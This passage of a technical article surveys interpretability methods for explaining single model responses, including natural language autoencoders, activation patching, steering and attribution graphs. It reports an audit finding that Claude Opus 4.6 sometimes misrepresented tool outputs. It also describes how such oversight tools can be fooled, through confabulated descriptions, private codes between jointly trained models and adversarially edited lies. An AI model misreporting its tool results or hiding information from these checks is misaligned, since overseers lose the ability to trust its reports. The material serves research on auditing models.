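The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to good reconstructions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start. The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

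Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If that error is 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

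### Anthropic's evidence for the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what information the activation should contain, and a grader tried to recover it from the descriptions alone. Scores on all five rose with FVE for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on every test. The results therefore show that the descriptions contain information about the text, but not that they add anything to it.

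They also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a hidden code, since training together could let them exchange information that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information seems to lie mostly in what the words mean.

A further experiment connected a description to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took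 the difference $\Delta$ between the resulting vectors. Then they added this difference to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} .$$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were barely coherent. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

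The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edit to the description into a vector with the effect that the edit suggests. It is weaker evidence that the original description correctly identified a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction might produce mice whatever the model had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a second experiment, which used the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers, although the edit did not name the new answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests that even here the added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. That would change the answer whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

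### How often the descriptions are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text in the resulting descriptions. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details, such as quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that does not appear there.

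The researchers looked for signs that a claim is true, including repetition. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Repetition is useful evidence, but the mentions don't confirm a claim independently, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the verbalizer may make the same mistake on each.

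Reconstruction was a weaker sign that a claim was true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. False claims close to the subject also helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones did.

All these results concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not extend their results to claims such as "the model suspects a trick", for which there is no such check.

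The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models confabulate heavily. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check each claim in a description against the text and to answer questions from the description alone. One task was to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates.

| Model that the NLA describes | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | Accuracy on questions about the text | Accuracy in picking the continuation |
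|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One example shows how a description can be very inaccurate but still useful. In the original text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader would correctly conclude that the text included someone's real name, which is enough to pick the right continuation.

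The percentages in the second column may overstate how often the NLAs are wrong about the model, because Lek and colleagues measured whether the text supported a statement rather than whether it was accurate about the computation. A true statement about what the model expected or suspected would also be unsupported by the text.

They also retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed roughly constant. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind would solve the problem.

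### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment showing that reconstruction depends little on whether the descriptions are true. In 2026, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. They then asked Claude to judge the claims in each NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

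| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Comparing only their FVEs would have given almost no reason to prefer the normal NLA.

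A likely explanation is that the reconstructor gets most of its accuracy from a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA, whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Wrong details may also help if they are wrong in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn.

The same researchers found that training removes some kinds of false content. In another run, they ended every warm-start summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped producing this sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without carrying information about the activation. False statements that vary with the text can survive training because they do carry such information.

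These were small NLAs for a small model, and their claims were much less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, which is also evidence against using FVE to measure whether an NLA's claims are true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested explanations from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. He changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a clear difference. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but collapsed when he masked their content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject.

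He also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For example, the verbalizer might write "attic" whenever the sweater was in the pantry, and the reconstructor would have learned to treat "attic" as "pantry". With a separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the codes, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Paraphrasing or translating a description might not reveal such a code, because the new version would still place the sweater in the attic.

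*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a general reason for these results. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to apologetic words and that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the mention of apologetic words alone. The claim about breaking bad news is the explanation, and training rewards it only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original. A false explanation that improved the reconstruction equally would earn the same reward.

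### Do verbalizers reveal more than the text does?

A true description of an activation is still useless if the evaluator could have learned the same thing from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) checks for this problem in two methods that preceded NLAs. One, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle.

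The researchers first used questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61%, compared with 68% from the text alone. High scores on these questions therefore do not show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input. The researchers also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. A language model that saw only the recovered text matched LIT on most of the question sets, so LIT could have been doing something similar internally.

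They then created a test that the verbalizer could not pass from the text alone. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, gave it only a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about that person. In one version, the facts fitted what a reader might guess from the name. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up the facts too, using details such as countries that do not exist. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

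| Facts that the model had learned | Country, from activations (LIT) | Country, from text only | Favourite food, from activations (LIT) | Favourite food, from text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 72% | 36% | 19% | 13% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT seemed to work only when it could guess the answer. In a reversed test, only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts. LIT still named the food from those facts 45% of the time, although the target model's activations could not have contained that information.

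Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and they used models with only 8 billion parameters. Later methods have done better on similar tests. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, in which their oracles had never seen the biographies. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% without the training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions stated a secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions in models fine-tuned to conceal it, although the NLAs had been trained on the original models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied an NLA to the difference in activations between such a model and its original, and recovered the word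 for most of the models they tested. Verbalizers can therefore sometimes read information that is in a model but not in its input.

For a typical evaluation record, the more relevant comparison is with a capable reader of the whole transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations apparently contained information that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen, so an evaluator with access to a strong model could have skipped the NLA.

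*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims about influence by turning explanations of model behaviour into predictions that an experiment can check, such as whether renaming a function's parameters would stop a model from misstating the function's range. A prediction counts as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. Bazzani and Mossing report that none of several tools that read activations, including NLAs, improved on a baseline that used only the transcript. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

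### Proposed remedies

One way to make an NLA more reliable is to add a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones to its training. Bazzani and Mossing did this during a short final phase, and checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they did so throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Their judge also ignored claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the reward does not directly improve the accuracy of the claims that evaluators most want to verify.

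Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction task instead. An ordinary reconstructor outputs a single vector. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and the description rules out up and down. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the description gets no reward for the information it adds. Flow-NLA rewards a description for narrowing down the set of possible activations. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% with the standard method to 61%, which is still a majority, at similar usefulness.

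Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that its activations are easier to read. While the model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from one of its layers. The model's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}} ,$$

where the first term is the usual language-modelling loss, the second is the classifiers' error and $w$ sets the balance. The model therefore has a reason to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can decode. Dingeto calls this decodability supervision.

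In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, fresh probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. But a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The extra training made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

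Dingeto also simulated an adversary that edits lies into descriptions while keeping reconstruction accurate. The edits removed about 87% of the reconstruction-score penalty for lying. A probe on the activation still separated lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95, but it did no better than chance on a model without the extra training.

The remedy relies mostly on a probe for checking, so it has the same limits as other probes. Someone must choose the facts in advance. The developer must also include them in training, so an evaluator cannot apply the method to a finished model to explain an old response. Dingeto tested it on simple content in small models, and no one knows whether it would work for something like Hannah's belief about the sweater.

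### Using a description in an evaluation record

Defenders of NLAs can fairly reply that much of this criticism is based on small models. The Opus 4.6 NLA was right about themes nearly two thirds of the time. Anthropic also recommends reading for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to check by other methods, as it did when it investigated a misreported tool result and unexpected switches of language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that such checks are least useful in the cases where evaluators most want an NLA, because a hidden goal or a suspicion of being tested may leave no independent evidence.

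For a single record, the best use of a description is to suggest an explanation that nobody has considered. Suppose descriptions at several tokens of the sweater run mention a psychology test, although neither the prompt nor the response does. The evaluator could then rewrite the story as an ordinary anecdote and see whether the answer changes. An oracle would be less useful here because the evaluator would have to think of the question first.

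A description such as "Hannah believes the sweater is in the pantry" would add much less. The verbalizer is a language model and could have inferred this from an activation that contained only "Hannah", "sweater" and "pantry", so the description wouldn't show that the model tracked her belief. Asking about Noah would be a better test, particularly if the model wrongly answered "pantry". If the description still read "Noah believes the sweater is in the bucket", the model might have represented his belief without using it, or the verbalizer might have solved the puzzle on its own.

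Readers may miss this possibility because a sentence is so easy to understand. When they see a probe score of 0.97, they ask what the probe measures and how often it is wrong. A sentence such as "The model believes that Hannah will look in the pantry" seems to need no interpretation, and it comes without an error rate. Readers can check the parts about Hannah and the pantry against the story, and may then trust the part about belief, which they can't check. Public descriptions of the method encourage this trust. For example, Anthropic's announcement described NLAs as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than the technical paper supports.

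*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares the problem to an experiment on human choices. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few differences in language between these explanations and genuine ones. The researchers could tell the two kinds apart only because they had a separate record of each choice.

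Besides the readings for all selected tokens, an evaluator who attaches a description should therefore include:

- several descriptions of each activation, since the verbalizer's wording varies from one sample to the next
- descriptions from the same positions in a comparison prompt, such as the version of the story that asks about Noah
- an explanation from a strong language model that saw only the transcript

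If the transcript alone leads to the same explanation, the NLA has added little. If only the NLA's descriptions mention a psychology test, and they mention it for the sweater run but not for ordinary stories of similar length, the evaluator has a hypothesis worth testing.

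## How can one test whether an internal state caused the response?

Suppose a probe and an NLA both indicate that the activations from the sweater run contain the information that Hannah knows where the sweater is. The saved activations could be identical whether or not the model used this information to choose "pantry". They record only what happened in that run, while a claim about influence is about what the model would have done if this information had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

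An evaluator who has the weights can test this by running the model again on the same text, changing one internal state, and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the alteration caused the change, because nothing else was altered. It is harder to determine what the alteration meant and whether the altered run provides any evidence about the original one.

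### Ablation, patching and steering

Each of these tests needs a score. For the sweater item, a convenient one is the logit of "pantry" minus the logit of "bucket", which picks up shifts too small to change the answer. (In a long response, one changed token can alter all the later ones, so the evaluator must either hold the text fixed or generate many continuations.)

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. The evaluator runs the prompt and notes the score, then runs it again with the chosen attention head's output replaced by zeros. If the score falls from 3 to 0.5, the head was supporting "pantry" in the first run.

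Zero is not always a neutral replacement. Suppose the head's output along some direction averages 5.0 over ordinary prompts and is 5.2 on the sweater story. The later layers were trained with values near 5, so setting the output to zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to the story. Substituting the average removes only the 0.2 particular to this prompt. Quirke used zeros, but compared the damage across several kinds of task to separate specific effects from general disruption.

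**Activation patching** replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on a different prompt. The replacement comes from the model itself, so it usually disrupts the model less than setting the activation to zero. The evaluator can also choose a second prompt that isolates one difference from the first.

**Steering** adds a vector $v$ to an activation with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

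The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as stories in which the character knows where the object is and stories in which the character does not. The evaluator tries several strengths and compares the results with those from random vectors of the same length. If subtracting the "knows" vector makes the model answer "bucket", the later layers respond to that direction. But the original run may have contained very little of it, so this result does not establish that the direction caused the original response. A closer test subtracts only the amount that was present, which is $(h \cdot v)\,v$ when $v$ has length 1.

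Steering at other tokens also helps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version of the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and found that steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break. A vector that merely promoted a word would probably have worked at other tokens too.

### A patching calculation

For a contrast prompt, the evaluator could keep the sweater story and ask where Noah will look, to which the right answer is "bucket". The test then has three steps:

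1. Run the original prompt and save the outputs of a chosen group of heads at the last token. The score is +3.
2. Run the contrast prompt. The score is −1, so the model favours "bucket".
3. Run the contrast prompt again, but replace the outputs of those heads with the saved ones. The score is now +2.

The patch has restored this share of the difference between the two runs:

$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{2 + 1}{3 + 1} = 75\% .$$

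So the outputs of these heads were enough to move the model three quarters of the way from its answer about Noah to its answer about Hannah. They did not necessarily account for 75% of the effect in the original run. Patching another group of heads might also restore 75%, and the shares for different components need not add up to 100%.

The share of the difference that the patch restores depends on the scale. If the model chooses only between the two words, scores of 3, −1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for "pantry". Measured in probabilities, the same patch restores 90% of the difference. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of scale can reverse the ranking of components by importance.

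The percentage restored also depends on how much the evaluator copies. Replacing the whole residual-stream vector at the last token after the last layer would restore 100%, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone. A high percentage is informative only when the patch covers a small part of the model.

An evaluator can also patch in the other direction, copying the heads' outputs from the Noah run into the Hannah run. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) defines activation patching this way, while Lan, Oozeer and colleagues define it as restoration. The two directions can give very different results. If the score fell only from 3 to 2.5, the heads could produce most of the effect, but the model could do almost as well without them.

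### Another contrast asks another question

The 75% applies to the difference between a question about Hannah and a question about Noah. A different contrast prompt would test for different information, even with the same heads and the same original run.

| Contrast prompt | What differs from the original | What the heads may carry if the patch restores a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks about Noah | The person in the question, and so the relevant belief | Whom the question concerns, or what that person believes |
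| Hannah moves the sweater from the pantry to the bucket | The final location, Hannah's belief and the last place in the story | The location, however the model arrived at it |
| Hannah leaves, and Noah moves the sweater to the pantry | Who moved the sweater, and whether Hannah knows | Hannah's knowledge, or who moved the sweater |
| Random words replace the story | Everything in the story | Anything the answer depends on |

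The second contrast cannot distinguish the three explanations of "pantry", because belief, location and last-mentioned place all change together. The first and third contrasts are more useful because the sweater still ends up in the pantry, and only a model that tracks belief should change its answer.

If the model also answers "pantry" for Noah in the contrast prompt, it has probably not tracked his belief, and there is little for a patch to explain. The percentage then becomes unreliable too. With scores of 3.0 and 2.8, a patch that moves the score by 0.1 restores 50% of the difference.

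### Attribution graphs

Patching tests only the components that the evaluator chooses. An attribution graph uses a single run to estimate how thousands of internal features influenced one another and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses.

The method starts by replacing the model's feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder uses learned features, like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder and the model's own attention heads together form the replacement model.

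In tests on an 18-layer model, the largest version of the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. The corrected version reproduces that run exactly, but the corrections have no interpretation.

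The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each token, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible output tokens. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct connections between the two. The input to a feature is the sum of the influences that reach it. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.0 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature adds 0.6 and an error node subtracts 0.2, the total input is 1.4.

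Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so software prunes the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output through all paths. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. In one example, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand, which makes the diagram readable but adds their own judgement.

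Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. They tested the longer path by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a model that looks up the state's capital should change its answer to Sacramento when the state changes to California.

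"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it describes its published cases as a biased sample of successes. Even in those cases, the explanations cover a small fraction of what the model computed. Researchers studying models in general can choose prompts on which the method works, but an evaluator who needs to explain one puzzling response can't, and may well get a graph that explains little.

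### Where the graphs fail

One common reason is that the graphs take the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for text that follows "(b)" was active on the correct answer. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected which tokens the attention heads attended to. A graph for the sweater item would probably have the same problem. It could trace the answer back to the word "pantry" without showing why the heads attended to that word, and the three explanations differ on why they did.

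Too many error nodes can also make a response impossible to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software, written with scrambled capitals and spelling. They could not trace the model's refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

A third gap is that a standard graph shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. When the model wrongly attempts an answer, this may be because something suppressed the "can't answer" features, which the graph would then leave out. To find these missing features, the researchers compared a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

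The replacement may also get the right result in a different way from the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial model whose computation was known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same output. The penalty for using many features can encourage this. The error is serious in a case like Dallas, where the question is whether an intermediate step took place.

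Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the real model. Across pairs of features, the estimated influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. When they altered the replacement model and the real model in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers. An edge between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long path.

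Later work has addressed some of these gaps. In a 2025 follow-up on their online publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers added attention to the graphs by attributing attention scores to features. This let them confirm several hypotheses they couldn't check before, though many questions about attention remain. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final diagram. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only how a reasoning model's computation differs from that of the model it was built from.

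### The tool result that Claude Opus 4.6 misreported

The run with the rigged calculator is one of the best-documented cases in which researchers used internal measurements to explain a single response. Anthropic published two accounts of it, the first in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the second in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper on NLAs in May.

An automated audit had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misrepresented a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In this run, the tool returned 492 and the model reported the correct answer, 491.

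From the transcript alone, this could be a lie about what the tool returned. The first internal measurements also suggested a lie, since sparse autoencoder features related to bugs and deception were active. So the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

They then computed an attribution graph for the answer and found two competing paths. One led from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output and supported 492. The other led from an "ends in 91" feature on the user's message, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. The second path was stronger. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its own earlier calculation, and that this explained the reported number better than an intention to deceive.

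The deception features became active after the model had written 491, which fits this conclusion. For the next token, an activation oracle similarly described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They inferred that the model recognised the discrepancy once it had given the answer.

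The NLA descriptions in the May paper also suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the attribution graph as a check on these descriptions. But in the February account, the graph came after the deception features and supplied the explanation. The NLA paper therefore shows that two methods agree, which is weaker evidence than if a later experiment had confirmed one method's prediction.

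There is good evidence that 491 was present before the tool call, but weaker evidence that it influenced the answer, because the graph estimates influence from gradients in an approximation of the model. Neither account reports an experiment that removed or replaced the early answer. An evaluator could patch in activations from a similar problem whose answer is 481, leaving the text and the tool's 492 unchanged. If the model then answered 481, that would be strong evidence that it was using the early calculation.

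Even that result would only partly explain the response. The model gave the precomputed answer because it attended to it more strongly than to the tool's output, but neither account explains why its attention differed. The model might have judged the tool to be wrong, or it might have given its own result more weight without making that judgement. The absence of deception features before the answer is evidence against a plan to deceive, but the autoencoder covered only one layer and may have had no feature for such a plan.

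### Effects that an intervention can hide or create

Interventions in the real model avoid the approximations of a replacement model, but they have other problems, such as **compensation**. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score for "pantry", and a later head adds an extra 1.5 whenever the first one adds nothing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, which makes it look unimportant.

The best-known example comes from a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers switched those heads off, backup heads that normally contribute little did much of the copying instead. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the ablation while holding the later heads at their original outputs. In the example with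 two heads, the score would then fall by the full 2.

The altered state may also be **unnatural**. After the patch in the sweater example, the model is processing a question about Noah while some of its heads produce the output for a question about Hannah. No ordinary prompt would put it in that state. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues warn that such changes can take activations outside their usual range and produce misleading scores. Ameisen and colleagues go further in their own tests, often setting a feature to the negative of its original strength, although the transcoder never produces negative strengths. Such a test can show that a feature matters, but the size of the effect is hard to relate to the original run.

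Patching can also **activate a pathway that the model was not using**. Quirke cites a 2023 demonstration of this by Makelov and colleagues. It can happen when an experimenter patches only one direction within an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the character knows the location and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in every ordinary story, although later layers would add four times its value to the score for "pantry". The activation is $(1, 0)$ in the original run and $(0, 0)$ in the contrast run. An experimenter who patches along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gets

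$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5) .$$

The score rises by 2 because the patch switched on the second entry, which played no part in either run. The experimenter may mistakenly conclude that the model used its information about the character's knowledge. Copying the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and has no effect, so both versions are worth running.

**Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour.** A circuit is a set of components that together perform some task. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues also cite work arguing that different circuits can match a behaviour equally well. If so, better measurements of that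 behaviour would not show which circuit is correct.

Researchers can disagree about a component's role even when they agree that it matters. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a head in a small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the head's largest weight in only 42% of cases. An evaluator who used the published label to describe what the head did in one run could easily be wrong. Results from one prompt are also less stable than averages. Quirke cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that found patching scores for single inputs vary greatly.

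### Two causes that are each enough

The sweater item is especially vulnerable to **overdetermination**, in which two causes are each enough to produce the result. Tracking Hannah's belief and repeating the last location both lead to "pantry", and the model may do both. Suppose the score is +3 if at least one of these mechanisms is working and −1 if neither is. Ablating either one alone leaves the score at +3, so an evaluator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither influenced the answer.

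Restoring the mechanisms one at a time gives the opposite impression. When both are off, switching either one back on returns the score to +3. The table compares this with a model that needs both mechanisms.

| How the mechanisms combine | Effect lost by removing one | Effect restored by adding one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0% | 100% |
| The model needs both | 100% | 0% |

Doing both tests therefore reveals more than doing only one. Removing components in combination also helps. For selected groups of five heads, Quirke measured all 31 possible subsets. This is impractical for a whole model, since the 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct form about 1.8 million pairs, not counting larger groups.

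If both mechanisms are sufficient to produce "pantry", there is no single reason for that response, and the evaluator should report both. A contrast prompt on which they give different answers, such as the question about Noah, doesn't change this, because it shows which mechanism determines the response when they conflict, and they did not conflict in the original run.

Ameisen and colleagues defend their graphs by arguing that it is too strict to require a mechanism to be necessary, because models often use several in parallel. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed correct because the other paths still supplied it. The test worked well here because the paths contribute different parts of the answer. They would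 have been much harder to separate if each had produced the whole number.

### Controls and converging evidence

Most researchers who use these methods accept the problems and argue that good controls can deal with many of them. Quirke's controls adapt well to the sweater item. In each case, the evaluator patches the same heads in the run about Noah but takes their outputs from a different source:

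- **The Noah run itself.** The score should not change. If it does, the software has an error.
- **An unrelated text that ends in "pantry".** If this raises the score as much as the outputs from the Hannah run did, the heads may carry only the word.
- **A story in which a character knows that a hat is on a shelf.** If the heads carry the fact that the character knows, the model should move towards "pantry". If they carry a location, it should move towards "shelf".
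- **Another story in which the character has missed the move.** This should have little effect. A large one would suggest that the patch transfers something general about such stories.

Another baseline is to patch the same number of randomly chosen heads from the Hannah run. Without such comparisons, the 75% could be due to almost anything that differs between the runs. In Quirke's experiment with clock times, the patch from an addition question seemed to work, but the matching control had a larger effect.

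A negative result also needs a control to show that the test could have detected an effect. Quirke trained small transformers to add and subtract, then searched each for a compact state that would switch the operation when copied into another prompt. The method found such a state in only one of three training runs. A failure to transfer may therefore mean that the model has no such state, or that the test targeted the wrong location.

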